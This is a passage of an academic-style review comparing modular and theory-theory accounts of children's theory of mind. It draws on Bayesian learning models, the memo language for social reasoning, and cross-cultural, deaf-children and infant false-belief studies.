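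They made this calculation in response to Gopnik and Meltzoff, who had said that parameters offer a child only "a choice of several options", whereas theory formation allows for genuinely new ideas. To separate the two views, Gopnik and Meltzoff had proposed a thought experiment in which children grow up in a universe very different from ours. Children who form theories should end up with ideas that fit the universe they grew up in, while those with modules should still have ideas that fit ours.

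Stich and Nichols imagine the experiment on *Star Trek*'s planet Vulcan, and suppose that objects there move, appear and vanish in bizarre ways. If the children learn how these objects behave, a modularist can say that the correct account was among the millions their module made available, and if they don't, that it wasn't. The children might also settle on some other account, much as children who hear a pidgin (a simplified mixture of languages) create a full language of their own. None of these results would refute the modular view.

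Theory-theory is easier to refute. In Gopnik and Meltzoff's version, children and scientists use the same methods to form theories, so it would be a problem for the view if scientists could work out how Vulcan operates and children could not. Stich and Nichols conclude that the experiment could count against theory-theory but never in its favour. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't give much support to the modular view, which fits every possible result and so predicts none of them.

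Scholl and Leslie, who are modularists, argue for avoiding parameters because a module with enough of them is effectively a theory, and little or no evidence could then support one description over the other. They prefer to propose a module with a single possible result because evidence could show that proposal to be wrong. They also admit that if anyone found cultural differences in the basic concepts, a modularist could explain them by adding parameters. Doing so would preserve the modular view but give up its main prediction, that these concepts are the same across cultures.

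Suppose someone proposes that children have three parameters, which determine whether beliefs can be false, whether wishes can affect objects directly and whether animals have beliefs. These allow eight possible psychologies. If children in some community grow up assuming that a whole family shares one set of beliefs, the proposal is wrong, because none of the eight includes this idea. If someone instead proposes 20 parameters without saying what they are, they can easily claim afterwards that this idea was one of the million options.

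So the trouble comes more from leaving the parameters unspecified than from having many of them. Even a list of a million options excludes infinitely many others, and a linguist who says exactly what each parameter does can be proved wrong. But as the list grows to cover everything that a child could plausibly learn from evidence, its predictions move closer to those of theory-theory. Gopnik and Meltzoff don't claim that children can form every logically possible theory either, so the two views then differ only over which ideas about minds children can learn.

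### Triggers and evidence

Experience may still change a module in a different way than it changes a theory. Konrad Lorenz showed that goslings treat the first medium-sized moving creature they see after hatching as their mother. Some of them followed Lorenz. The sight of him triggered this behaviour but was not good evidence that he was their mother, and the goslings did not weigh it against anything. A scientist, by contrast, adopts a new theory because the evidence supports it.

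Modularists usually say that experience sets parameters by triggering. But in grammar, a trigger can also be good evidence. A sentence without a subject may flip the null-subject parameter, but it would also lead a careful observer to conclude that the language allows such sentences. Gopnik and Meltzoff concede that a rational process "may not be profoundly different" from one in which evidence triggers a great many parameters. They also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that children's ideas about objects, actions and kinds of things change in the rational way. Distinguishing triggering from rational change would require cases where the two predict different results, such as input that sets off a change without supporting it, or evidence that arrives after a parameter should already have settled.

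### Acquired modules

Both fixed and parameterised modules start from a specialised innate structure. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that specialisation could instead result from development. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), a summary of her 1992 book, she argues that the mind begins with small innate biases rather than ready-made modules. These biases direct a baby's attention to certain things, and the systems that process those things gradually become modular.

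This puts her between Fodor and Jean Piaget, who thought that children build their understanding without such specialised starting points. Unlike Piaget, she argues that children's thinking rarely changes in every domain at once. Simon Baron-Cohen, who had helped develop the view of autism as a missing module, moved to a similar middle position. Baron-Cohen (1999) suggests that strong innate modularity and a purely general learning mechanism may both be untenable, and proposes a "minimalist innate modularity".

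Reading is the clearest example of an acquired specialisation. *Domain Specificity vs. Domain Generality* contrasts it with recognising faces, which people have needed to do throughout their evolution. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, so everyone has to learn to read. Yet reading becomes fast and mandatory, like the processes on Fodor's list. A fluent reader who looks at the word "chocolate" cannot help reading it, and does so almost instantly.

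*Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* describes brain imaging evidence that the right temporoparietal junction also becomes more selective for mental states during childhood. By adulthood it responds more to beliefs and desires than to photographs or maps. An area that responds to written words develops similarly, partly by responding less to faces. Deaf children who first encountered sign language late showed less selectivity for mental states, which suggests that experience contributes to it.

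Richardson, Lisandrelli and colleagues (2018), in *Development of the social brain from age three to twelve years*, showed a short film to 122 children and 33 adults in a scanner. Some parts of the film were about the characters' thoughts and others were about their physical pain. By age 3, the children already used distinct brain networks for the two, and these networks became more specialised as the children got older. The networks did not change suddenly when children began to pass false-belief tasks. This fits gradual specialisation better than an abrupt change at age 4, although a small change in a few connections might not show up in a scanner.

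The growth with age is uncertain. *Evolving brain function and connectivity patterns during mentalizing in children and adults* reports a weak correlation (0.27) between children's age and activity in the right temporoparietal junction that was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A specialised area does not have to be encapsulated, either. The networks that Richardson and colleagues found at age 3 are also compatible with an innate module, because nobody scanned these children at birth.

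Karmiloff-Smith thought that another process, which she called representational redescription, works alongside modularisation. It gradually turns information that is at first merely *in* a system into explicit knowledge that the system can use. A child might respond correctly to someone's mistake long before she can explain it or think about it in another setting. On this account, development makes some processing more automatic and some knowledge more flexible, so one would not expect all knowledge about minds to end up inside an acquired module.

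### Four routes to the same ability

Scholl and Leslie distinguish four ways in which someone could acquire a modular capacity. The examples for internal development and parameters come from elsewhere in their discussion:

| Route | What experience contributes | Possible results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering | Starts and tunes an innate capacity | One | Leslie's theory-of-mind mechanism |
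| Parameter setting | Selects among innate options | A limited number, fixed in advance | The null-subject rule; Segal's switch |
| Internal development | Supplies the limited information that the module lets in | Variations on an innate core | The vocabulary of a language module |
| Learning by induction | Supplies content without special restrictions | Potentially infinite | Bird-watching or wine-tasting |

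They say that debates about modules usually group triggering with parameter setting, contrast both with induction, and overlook development within the module itself. A belief module that developed in this way might improve its predictions by using what it registers about where people look, while ignoring what the child has heard about their character.

Scholl and Leslie cite Karmiloff-Smith on learning by induction, in which a skill may have no innate basis and become encapsulated only later. Her account also includes innate biases in attention, so it only partly fits that category.

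All four routes could lead to an adult who understands a false belief at once and cannot help doing so. Finding that an adult's theory of mind is fast, mandatory or even encapsulated therefore doesn't show that it is innate. Showing that requires evidence of how the ability developed, whether in a person or in a neural network.

The acquired-module account is closest to theory-theory while the child is still learning, because the child can draw on any kind of evidence. The two accounts differ once the module has become encapsulated, because only a theory remains open to revision by anything relevant.

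## Theory of mind as a theory that is revised

Theory-theorists think people's understanding of minds stays open to revision. Josef Perner published a version of this view in 1991. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued for it in *Why the child's theory of mind really is a theory* (1992) and extended their argument in 1994, and Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff published a book on it in 1997. All of them think a 4-year-old's knowledge of minds resembles a scientific theory, but they disagree about whether children acquire it as scientists acquire theories. According to Leslie (2000), in *How to acquire a 'representational theory of mind'*, Perner compares only the knowledge itself to a scientific theory, while Gopnik and Meltzoff also compare the way children acquire it to scientific discovery.

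People have done organised science for only about 500 years, too short a time for evolution to have produced a special ability for it. In *The Scientist as Child*, Gopnik (1996) argues that scientists use abilities that evolved to help children learn during their unusually long immaturity. Children don't publish papers or reflect on their methods, but Gopnik attributes this difference to the problems they work on. A baby with some mixing bowls has all the evidence she needs about how objects fit together, whereas physicists looking for the Higgs boson needed public money and a division of labour.

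### What counts as a theory

On Gopnik's account, a theory explains what people observe through things they can't observe, which causal laws link to one another and to the evidence. For minds, seeing something causes a belief, and a belief and a desire together cause an action. Because the laws form a system, people can use them to predict cases other than the ones the laws were based on. A child who understands that Maxi didn't see his chocolate being moved can work out where he will look, what he will say and how he will feel when he opens the empty cupboard. Four-year-olds can do this for unfamiliar stories, such as one about a rock that is really a painted sponge, and they justify their answers by citing what the person wanted or saw.

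Leslie objects that a child's grammar has all these features too. It uses categories that nobody can hear, such as "noun phrase", its rules work together, and it lets the child understand sentences she has never heard before. But a child who speaks English does not have a theory of English in the sense that Chomsky has one. Leslie adds that scientists can state their theories, while theory-theorists have had trouble stating a 4-year-old's theory of belief.

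Gopnik and Wellman conceded in 1994 that a module could also contain abstract knowledge, but they thought it could not overturn its own principles in response to evidence. Leslie replies that modules revise themselves too, as a language module does when it learns words. That is true, but learning a word doesn't change how the module works. Gopnik means a larger change, in which evidence alters the rules a child uses to interpret evidence, until the child has different concepts from the ones they started with. So the dispute is mainly about how children's ideas change, and much less about what those ideas are at any one age.

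### From desire to belief

Theory-theorists propose that children understand desires before beliefs. In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Gopnik had an adult show disgust at crackers and pleasure at raw broccoli. Young children who themselves preferred the crackers still gave her the broccoli. Two-year-olds explain actions by what people want, and in the following year they begin to mention beliefs, but only true ones. They seem to assume that perception is always accurate, so that anyone looking in the right direction knows what is there. At about 4 they begin to understand that a belief depends on what a person has seen and may be wrong.

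Perner described this last step as the discovery that beliefs are representations. Leslie suggests that the obvious way to discover this would be to think of beliefs as pictures in the head. On this view, Sally leaves with a mental photograph of her marble in the basket and consults it when she comes back. If children thought of beliefs this way, outdated photographs should be no harder for them to understand than false beliefs, but typical children did slightly worse on the photograph tasks than on the false-belief tasks. By 1995 Perner had replaced the general theory of representation with one that applied only to mental representations. Leslie objects that the only evidence for this theory is that children pass the false-belief task, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. This criticism of Perner seems right, but the progression from understanding desire to understanding belief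 does not depend on thinking of beliefs as pictures.

Gopnik also draws on the history of science to describe how the change happens. When a theory fails, scientists tend at first to dismiss the failures as noise. Later they add special assumptions to account for them, usually in the old theory's vocabulary. These assumptions make the theory less coherent, but scientists keep using it until they have an alternative. The new idea often comes from a neglected part of the old theory, as when Darwin took the idea of selection from animal breeding. Scientists first apply it to the cases the old theory got wrong, and only later notice that it also explains everything the old theory did.

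Young 3-year-olds appear to ignore counterevidence, as when they misreport their own mistake in the Smarties task. Seeing another child's surprise at the contents of the tube does not change their minds either. Older 3-year-olds sometimes mention a false belief when an adult presses them to explain why someone searched in the wrong place, or when the question is closely tied to wanting or seeing, but they don't yet use the idea generally. This fits Gopnik's sequence, but the younger children's apparent disregard of counterevidence could have another explanation. The children whom Freeman and Lacohée helped by using a picture had trouble retrieving the evidence, which is different from holding a theory that distorts it.

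### How much evidence a revision takes

Bayes' rule helps explain why children keep a theory that regularly fails, even if they respond to evidence. The rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis.

Suppose that a child is considering two hypotheses. A is that people act on how things are, and B is that they act on what they have seen. She starts out thinking that B has only a 5% chance of being right. Then she watches someone who missed a move search in the old place. This has a probability of 0.1 if A is true and 0.9 if B is true. Her new confidence in B should be:

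P(B | search) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

Repeating the calculation for a second such search, starting from 32%, gives 81%. The calculation is easier to follow in odds. B starts at 1 to 19, and each search in the old place multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds are 9 to 19 after one search and 81 to 19 after two, and a third search would bring B to about 97%.

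At this rate a child could revise her theory in an afternoon, whereas real children take months. One reason is that people often hear about changes they did not see. If someone who missed the move searches in the new place, that search is evidence for A, and under the numbers above it cancels out one search in the old place. The example also gives the child exact probabilities, which a real child would have to learn.

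Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), including Gopnik and Wellman, built a model with both complications in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*. It compares a copy theory, on which Sally's belief always matches the toy's real location, with a perspective theory, on which she keeps her old belief unless she could see the toy move or found out in some other way. The perspective theory therefore has an extra parameter, the probability that someone finds out without seeing. Both theories also allow a small probability that Sally wants something other than her toy.

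The two theories are not equally vulnerable to surprises. Take the average values that Goodman and colleagues assumed, which are 1 in 11 for wanting something else and 1 in 6 for finding out some other way:

| Sally missed the move and searches in | Copy theory | Perspective theory | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old place | 0.05 | 0.80 | About 18 to 1 for the perspective theory |
| The new place | 0.95 | 0.20 | About 5 to 1 for the copy theory |

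The copy theory can explain Sally searching in the old place only by a strange desire, such as wanting the basket itself. The perspective theory can explain a search in the new place either by a strange desire or by someone having told her that the object was moved.

Goodman and colleagues then gave the model simulated experience in batches of 27 events. In 20 of them, the person saw the move and searched correctly. In six, the person missed it but searched correctly anyway, as parents often seem to know things they did not see. In the remaining one, the person searched in the old place. The copy theory is right about 26 of the 27 events, and at first it is the more probable theory. This is partly because the perspective theory has an extra adjustable number, which spreads its probability over more possible patterns of behaviour and leaves less for each. Statisticians call this penalty the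 Bayesian Occam's razor.

As the batches accumulate, the perspective theory's number adjusts to the fact that people usually find out somehow. The theory's remaining advantage is that it predicts mistakes when somebody has missed something, while the copy theory allows them at any time. In the long run, this multiplies the perspective theory's odds by about 4 with each batch. A child could therefore reasonably keep the copy theory through many failures and still give it up eventually. How long this takes depends on the mix of events. Goodman and colleagues invented the mix they used, and they say somebody needs to study what children actually see.

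They also tested 49 children aged 3 and 4 at a science museum, and excluded four who failed a memory check. Each child heard two stories like the Sally and Anne task, predicted where the character would go and then saw the outcome. In one story, the character went to the object's old location. In the other, "psychic" story, she went straight to the new location without having seen the move. Fifteen children predicted the real location both times and 20 predicted the old one both times. The other ten first predicted the real location, saw the character go to the old one, and predicted the old one in the next story. No child who started with the correct prediction gave it up after the psychic outcome.

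The children's explanations differed too. One child who had predicted the real location explained the character's mistake by saying, "well, that's where she wants to look", which is the kind of patch in old vocabulary that Gopnik describes. A child who had predicted the old location explained the psychic outcome by supposing that the boy had heard his sister moving about. The ten who switched still gave explanations much like those of the children who had got both predictions wrong, so their predictions seem to have changed before their explanations did.

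The model predicts the one-way switching, but Leslie's account can also explain it. If 3-year-olds have the concept of belief but cannot yet inhibit the real location, watching Sally walk to the basket might draw enough attention to it to help them with the next story. Children who can already inhibit the real location would have no reason to get worse. The experimenter also asked where Sally would go "first", a word that Leslie and Surian found very helpful to children of about this age. The explanations are harder to account for this way, but they came from a small group.

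Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, later restated the whole theory-theory in terms of probabilistic causal models and Bayesian learning, which makes it much more precise. But Bayes' rule only shifts confidence between hypotheses a learner already has, and as Goodman and colleagues acknowledge, their simulated child had just two. The rule does not explain how a child would come up with the second one.

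### A theory as a small programming language

The 2006 model is also limited to one person, one toy and two hiding places, so a story with a second person would need a new model. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, compare such models to circuit diagrams, each of which describes a particular circuit but isn't the theory of electromagnetism. They propose that a theory of mind is more like a small programming language, and that thinking about a social situation is like writing a short program in it.

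Their example is memo, a real programming language for modeling social reasoning. Where a general-purpose language has words like "if" and "while", memo has "chooses", "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Suppose Ali chooses a bar after work, preferring good ones near his office. Zoe wants to meet him but isn't sure where he will go. The programmer writes "Zoe thinks" followed by a smaller program in brackets, which is Zoe's model of how Ali chooses. That program can contain another "thinks", so the same few words can describe any number of people thinking about one another. "Knows" is simpler and gives Zoe access to a fact in the main program, such as the bar Ali actually chose.

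Chandra and colleagues say that memo counts as a theory because it doesn't let programmers write certain things. For example, if a programmer writes that Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali is in, even though she isn't sure which one that is, memo stops with an error, because Zoe would have to be clairvoyant. WebPPL, a more general probabilistic programming language, runs the equivalent program and gives a nearly 100% chance that they meet.

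Memo has no information about bars or offices, so the programmer has to supply it. In a model of a hungry student looking for a food truck, ordinary Python code stores the map and computes where each step leads, while memo computes what the student will do given her goal. Memo can also call other specialised software. For a scene in which a figure jumps over a hidden part of the screen, Chandra and colleagues connected memo to another team's physics simulator, and the combined program inferred that there was probably a wall.

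Fodor objected that almost any fact can bear on what someone believes. One answer is that the part that reasons about minds can be closed to outside interference and still work with whatever facts it receives. The philosopher Peter Carruthers calls this wide-scope encapsulation, meaning that a system can consult any part of what a person knows, but only a small part at a time.

Something still has to select the relevant facts. Chandra and colleagues used the open-weight language model DeepSeek v4 for this and gave it memo's manual. In one test story, Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends and buys a plane ticket. DeepSeek was asked whether Travis thinks she studies at Irvine. It listed the campuses, estimated how attractive each way of travelling to them would be and wrote a memo program. The program's result was that he probably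 doesn't, since Irvine is an easy drive. When the question was only about driving times, DeepSeek used ordinary Python instead. The arrangement can work, but DeepSeek had already selected the relevant facts before memo ran, and that selection is the part of the problem that worried Fodor most.

### From a child's language to an adult's

To represent a 3-year-old's theory of mind, Chandra and colleagues remove "thinks" from memo, along with "observes", which updates a belief when someone learns something. They call the result memo-junior. In the Smarties task, a child who has seen pencils in the tube has to say what a friend outside will expect. Simplified, the adult program is:

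```
box: contents = pencils
friend: thinks [ box: contents = sweets ]
friend: chooses the guess most likely to be right
```

In memo-junior the second line is impossible. The closest substitute is:

```
friend: knows the contents of the box
```

The friend then guesses pencils, the answer most 3-year-olds give. The difference between the two languages also suggests why children understand desires first. "Wants" needs no separate program in brackets, because memo finds the states that would satisfy a desire by searching through what could happen next, so memo-junior can handle the broccoli experiment.

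Every memo-junior program also runs in memo, but some memo programs have no equivalent in memo-junior. In this exact sense, an older child could have ideas that a younger one cannot express. The younger child might first get the idea of "thinks" from hearing people talk about what others think, or by noticing a pattern that recurs in her programs and turning it into a single reusable word, as some existing software does. She could then compare the two languages by Bayes' rule and keep "thinks" if its better predictions justify the extra complexity.

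A child who is revising her theory of mind might use both the old and the new theory for a while. Jennifer Amsterlaw and Wellman found that children could appear to use two or three different theories of mind on the same day. Similarly, after Python 3 came out in 2008, programmers kept using the incompatible Python 2 until 2020 because so much of their existing work depended on it.

No one has yet built a program that gets from memo-junior to memo by itself, and Chandra and colleagues describe the proposal as a sketch. They also assume that 3-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs. On Leslie's account, children would have "thinks" from the start but would struggle to choose what to put in the brackets. A programming language could describe that situation just as well, so the proposal makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it.

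The debate tends to conflate whether a theory of mind can change during use with whether it can change over development. Someone using memo cannot change how it reasons about beliefs, but its developers can do so in the next version. A theory of mind might likewise be encapsulated while a person is using it and still change over the years. A child has no developers, so her own learning would have to make the changes. If that learning can draw on any relevant evidence, the theory-theorists are right about development even if the finished system looks like a module. If it can use only a few kinds of evidence, she has the sort of module that Scholl and Leslie describe, which develops internally.

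### Whether children agree too much to be scientists

Scholl and Leslie's main argument against theory-theory is that children's concepts of mind are more uniform than scientists' theories. Gopnik replies that scientists also agree when they share a starting theory and evidence, and cites shared Nobel Prizes and simultaneous discoveries such as the calculus and evolution by natural selection. No one takes such agreement as evidence that the calculus is innate. Scientists usually differ because their evidence is scarce and they have to take much of it on trust, whereas children have evidence about people all around them.

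Scholl and Leslie call the claim that scientists with the same data reach the same conclusions "simply false", since agreement in science usually follows long argument. They are probably right as a general rule, and a list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out the cases where people with the same data reached different conclusions. But Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so it is at least possible for scientists to agree without persuading each other.

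The Bayesian example shows how uniformity could arise among children. If one child starts with 5% confidence in B and another with only 0.5%, then after four searches in the old place the first is at 99.7% and the second at 97%, without the children ever discussing B. The tenfold difference at the start hardly matters any more. They converge only if both have thought of B and see similar events, and a child who sees fewer informative events should take longer. A fixed module would produce uniformity, but theory-theory also predicts it wherever children have similar evidence.

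Leslie also makes an argument that does not depend on uniformity. Children with an IQ of about 64 have great difficulty learning even elementary science, but many of them pass false-belief tasks. If children learned about minds with the abilities that people use to learn science, he argues, these children should struggle with both. But the children with Down syndrome in the 1985 study were about 10 years old, so they had had some six years more than typical 4-year-olds to collect everyday evidence about people, and extra evidence can make up for slower learning. The autistic children in that study are harder for theory-theory to explain, because most of them failed even though they were older and had higher IQs than the children with Down syndrome. A theory-theorist would have to say that they had noticed less of the relevant evidence, or that they could not show what they knew in a spoken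 task.

Leslie also asks why evolution would give children a false theory of belief that they must replace within a few years. Theory-theorists had asked modularists much the same question. But this copy theory is still useful if it is right 26 times out of 27, and a child who can revise it does not need the correct theory at birth. Theory-theory does require that evidence itself affect which theories children form. Gopnik accepts that children who receive different patterns of evidence should construct different theories, and psychologists have tested part of this by giving 3-year-olds extra evidence about false beliefs.

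## What experience changes in human theory of mind

Virginia Slaughter and Gopnik gave children this kind of extra evidence in *Conceptual Coherence in the Child's Theory of Mind* (1996). They divided preschoolers who had failed a false-belief task into three groups. One group practised on beliefs, another practised only on desires and on what people can see, and a control group did number problems. Afterwards, both groups that had practised on mental states did better on false-belief tasks than the control group, although the adults had taught the second group nothing about beliefs.

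Theory-theorists expect this kind of transfer because they think children's ideas about wanting, seeing and believing form one connected theory. A child who learns that people see different things from different places has part of what she needs to work out what Sally believes. Modularists can instead attribute the transfer to selection processing, which in Leslie's account suppresses the tempting answer. Leslie describes it as non-modular and open to instruction, so practice at setting aside one's own view might help children use a concept of belief they already have.

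*Training children's theory-of-mind* (Hofmann et al., 2016) pooled 45 controlled experiments with 1,529 children. A few lessons raised scores by 0.75 standard deviations, which puts the average trained child ahead of about 77% of untrained ones. But the children were about 5 years old on average, and typical children of that age soon pass false-belief tasks without lessons, so training mainly helped them pass earlier.

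### Siblings and conversation

The sibling advantage reported in *Theory of Mind Is Contagious* (Perner, Ruffman and Leekam, 1994) is also an effect on timing. Ted Ruffman and colleagues studied 444 English and Japanese children in *Older (but Not Younger) Siblings Facilitate False Belief Understanding* (1998). Children did better on false-belief tasks the more older siblings they had, but younger siblings didn't help. Children under about 3 years and 2 months got no benefit from older siblings either.

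The finding that only older siblings help children develop a theory of mind fits both the modular account and theory-theory. Scholl and Leslie think siblings provide more of the social interaction that triggers and tunes the module. They point out that living near adult relatives also helps, and that the benefit seems to come from exposure rather than teaching. A theory-theorist would say that an older sister who hides a toy and lies about it gives a child evidence about false beliefs that a baby brother cannot.

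Deaf children show much longer delays. Most have hearing parents, who often learn to sign late or not very well, so the children see people act but have few conversations about what people think. In *Deafness, Conversation and Theory of Mind* (1995), Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested 26 signing deaf children in Australia, aged 8 to 13 and of normal intelligence. Only 35% passed a false-belief task that most hearing children pass by about age 5.

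Deafness itself doesn't cause the delay some deaf children show in theory of mind. For *Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children aged about 4 to 8. Those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age, while those with hearing parents were behind, even on tasks that needed little language.

It is tempting to take a delay of several years as evidence that children learn about minds from experience. But suppose that a child needs *N* relevant experiences before she understands false beliefs, and has *r* of them a month. The time she needs is:

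T = N / r

A child who has half as many of these experiences each month takes twice as long. Modularists and theory-theorists can both use this formula, but for modularists *N* is the number of experiences needed to trigger the module, while for theory-theorists it is the amount of evidence needed to overturn the old theory. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to hold the amount of social experience constant and vary what it was evidence for. Slaughter and Gopnik's control group shows that attention from an adult is not enough, but their lessons about minds could have worked either as a trigger or as evidence.

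### Adults who fail the false-belief task

Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until a school in Managua brought many of them together in the late 1970s. The children there began to create a new sign language, and later pupils made it richer. The early form had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared users of the earlier and later forms of the sign language on a false-belief task that needed little language. Adults who had learned the early form as children produced few signs for mental states and generally failed the task. Younger signers, who had learned the richer form, did better. When Pyers and Senghas tested the adults again two years later, those who had acquired more of these signs had also improved on the task. The groups were small, but the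 improvement in the same people makes it unlikely that the gap came only from some other difference between the generations.

Adults could fail theory-of-mind tests even if theory of mind is a fixed module. Scholl and Leslie allow that a module may not develop fully, or at all, without the right input. But they also compare the module to vision, which never develops normally after early deprivation. The Nicaraguan adults improved long after childhood, so if a module is responsible, it either has a far longer sensitive period than vision or has no sensitive period.

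A simple version of theory-theory also has trouble explaining this result. These adults had watched people look for things in the wrong place since childhood. In Goodman and colleagues' model, a learner who sees enough such events reaches the correct theory without any conversation. Either the adults had never thought of the correct theory or they needed evidence that behaviour alone does not provide. Conversation could help in both cases, because people who talk about what others think provide the idea as well as examples of it. Pyers and Senghas concluded that language contributes something beyond social experience.

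### The same steps in a different order

In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), Henry Wellman and David Liu arranged five tasks by difficulty for American preschoolers:

- Different desires: someone else likes a different snack from the one the child likes.
- Different beliefs: someone else thinks a cat is in one place while the child thinks it is in another, and neither knows who is right.
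- Knowledge: the child has seen what is in a drawer, and has to say whether someone who hasn't looked knows what is there.
- False belief: someone is mistaken about what a familiar container holds.
- Hidden emotion: a boy feels one way but shows another feeling on his face.

Wellman and colleagues (2006) then gave the tasks to 140 children in Beijing and compared them with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children*. Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues (2011) did the same with 58 Iranian and 77 Australian children in *Culture and the Sequence of Steps in Theory of Mind Development*. In both China and Iran, the second and third steps were the other way round:

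| Step | United States and Australia | China and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different desires | Different desires |
| 2 | Different beliefs | Knowledge |
| 3 | Knowledge | Different beliefs |
| 4 | False belief | False belief |
| 5 | Hidden emotion | Hidden emotion |

Shahaeian and colleagues had predicted the Iranian order. They reasoned that Iranian families, like Chinese ones, emphasise acquiring knowledge, respecting parents and avoiding disputes, whereas Australian children hear more about differences of opinion. The Iranian and Australian children did not differ in how many steps they had mastered overall, so the Iranian children were not simply slower.

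Changes in the order of steps are harder to explain with a fixed module than delays are. Suppose a module matures on a single schedule, with one step at age 3½ and another at 4. If a lack of experience makes everything take one and a half times as long, the steps come at 5¼ and 6, still in the same order. *Steps in Theory-of-Mind Development for Children With Deafness or Autism* (Peterson, Wellman and Liu, 2005) reports this pattern in deaf children with hearing parents, who go through the steps late but in the usual Western order. To reverse two steps, experience has to speed up one more than the other.

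Scholl and Leslie had already allowed for this in 1999. They suggested that theory of mind may be a collection of capacities, each with its own trigger, and they counted effects on the order in which children master false-belief tasks as effects on the timetable. A modularist could therefore say that talk about knowledge triggers one capacity and talk about opinions triggers another. This explanation is consistent, but a modularist who accepts it has to give up the idea that the module's own schedule fixes the order. It also leads to the same prediction about Iran as theory-theory does, and only after someone has found out what Iranian parents talk about.

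I think the change in order counts against a single built-in sequence, but much less against an innate concept of belief. False belief comes fourth in both columns, and Scholl and Leslie's list of basic concepts includes belief, desire and pretence, but not knowledge. Chinese and Iranian children might also understand that people have different beliefs but be less willing to say so to an adult.

### What was missing in 1999

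Scholl and Leslie claimed that all normal children acquire the same theory of mind at roughly the same time. They based this partly on a 1990 review in which Paul Harris called the data limited but encouraging, and on Segal's remark that the few existing studies showed an identical pattern everywhere. The Chinese, Iranian and Nicaraguan results all came later.

*Theory of Mind Development in Chinese Children* (Liu and colleagues, 2008) combined results from thousands of Chinese and North American children. Scores rose with age in much the same way everywhere, but children in some communities were as much as two years behind those in others. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found an even longer delay in Samoa, where most children did not pass a false-belief task until about age 8 (*Synchrony in the Onset of Mental State Understanding Across Cultures?*, 2013).

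"Roughly the same time" now looks wrong, unless "roughly" covers a gap of several years. The claim that children everywhere end up with the same basic concepts holds up better, because none of these studies found a community with a different concept of belief. But theory-theory also predicts this if people everywhere act on beliefs and desires. Scholl and Leslie agree with Gopnik that the telling experiment would be to raise a child among people with a radically different theory of mind and see whether the child picked it up just as easily, but nobody can do this with children.

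### Looking for the concept in infants

A modularist can explain nearly all the effects of experience by saying that children already have the concept of belief but need help to use it. Psychologists have therefore looked for the concept in babies, who have had few conversations and no lessons. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) relied on babies' tendency to look longer at events they do not expect.

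Infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and reach into the box twice more. In one version of the experiment, the toy then moved into a yellow box while closed doors blocked the actor's view. She opened the doors, reached into one of the boxes and kept still while the researchers timed how long the infants looked. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, as if they had expected her to reach into the green one by mistake.

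In another version, the actor watched the toy go into the yellow box but missed its return to the green one. The infants looked longer when she reached into the green box, even though she had always reached there before and the toy was there again. So they were not just expecting her to reach where the toy was or where she had reached before. In two true-belief versions, infants also looked longer when her reach did not fit her belief. Each of the 56 infants saw only one version and one kind of reach, so there were only seven infants per combination.

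Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds already have at least a rudimentary understanding that people act on beliefs and that beliefs can be false. They preferred this reading partly because they assumed that children are born with an abstract system for interpreting behaviour and mainly have to learn which mental states lead to which actions. Leslie welcomed the result as support for his proposed mechanism. He had thought the mechanism began to represent beliefs in a child's third year, but now suggested that it might do so in the second, along with pretence and desire. This change shows that his account only loosely constrains the age at which a concept appears.

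Ruffman and Perner replied that infants might use a rule such as "people look for objects where they last saw them". Infants are good at picking up statistical patterns and could learn such a rule without knowing what a belief is. Onishi and Baillargeon had anticipated this objection and cited other experiments of their own, in which infants predicted where an actor would search when she had not seen the toy disappear and had to infer its location from clues. A concept of belief would explain these results more simply than a separate rule for each kind of clue. This argument is fair if other laboratories can replicate the results.

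### Whether the infant results hold up

Many of them have not. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, estimated that the original effect was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is enormous for a study of babies. They ran two adapted versions with infants of about 18 months, changing the second on advice from Onishi and Baillargeon:

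| | Infants | Reach to where the actor left the toy | Reach to where the toy really was |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 43 | 21.0 seconds | 18.3 seconds |
| Second version | 79 | 18.1 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

If the infants had attributed a false belief, they should have looked longer at the reach in the last column. The differences were small, in the opposite direction, and not statistically significant. Powell and colleagues did not follow the original procedure exactly and had no true-belief condition, but their first sample alone was large enough that they would very likely have detected an effect of the original size.

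They had more success with tasks that an infant can solve by noticing that someone does not know something. In one, an experimenter pulled at the locked box where she had left a toy, not knowing that someone had moved the toy to another box. Of 94 infants, 63% helped by going to the box with the toy instead of the one she was pulling. Those infants may have understood that she falsely believed the toy was in the first box, or only that she wanted the toy and didn't know where it was. In another task, 2-year-olds told or showed a returning adult where a toy was about twice as often when he had not seen it moved as when he had.

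Powell and colleagues suggest that infants may track who knows what without consistently representing what a mistaken person believes. An infant who knows only that the actor is ignorant has no reason to expect her to reach into one box rather than the other, which would explain the similar looking times. This also fits theory-theory's sequence, in which children understand seeing and wanting before false beliefs. A modularist could reply that the tasks still demand too much of infants.

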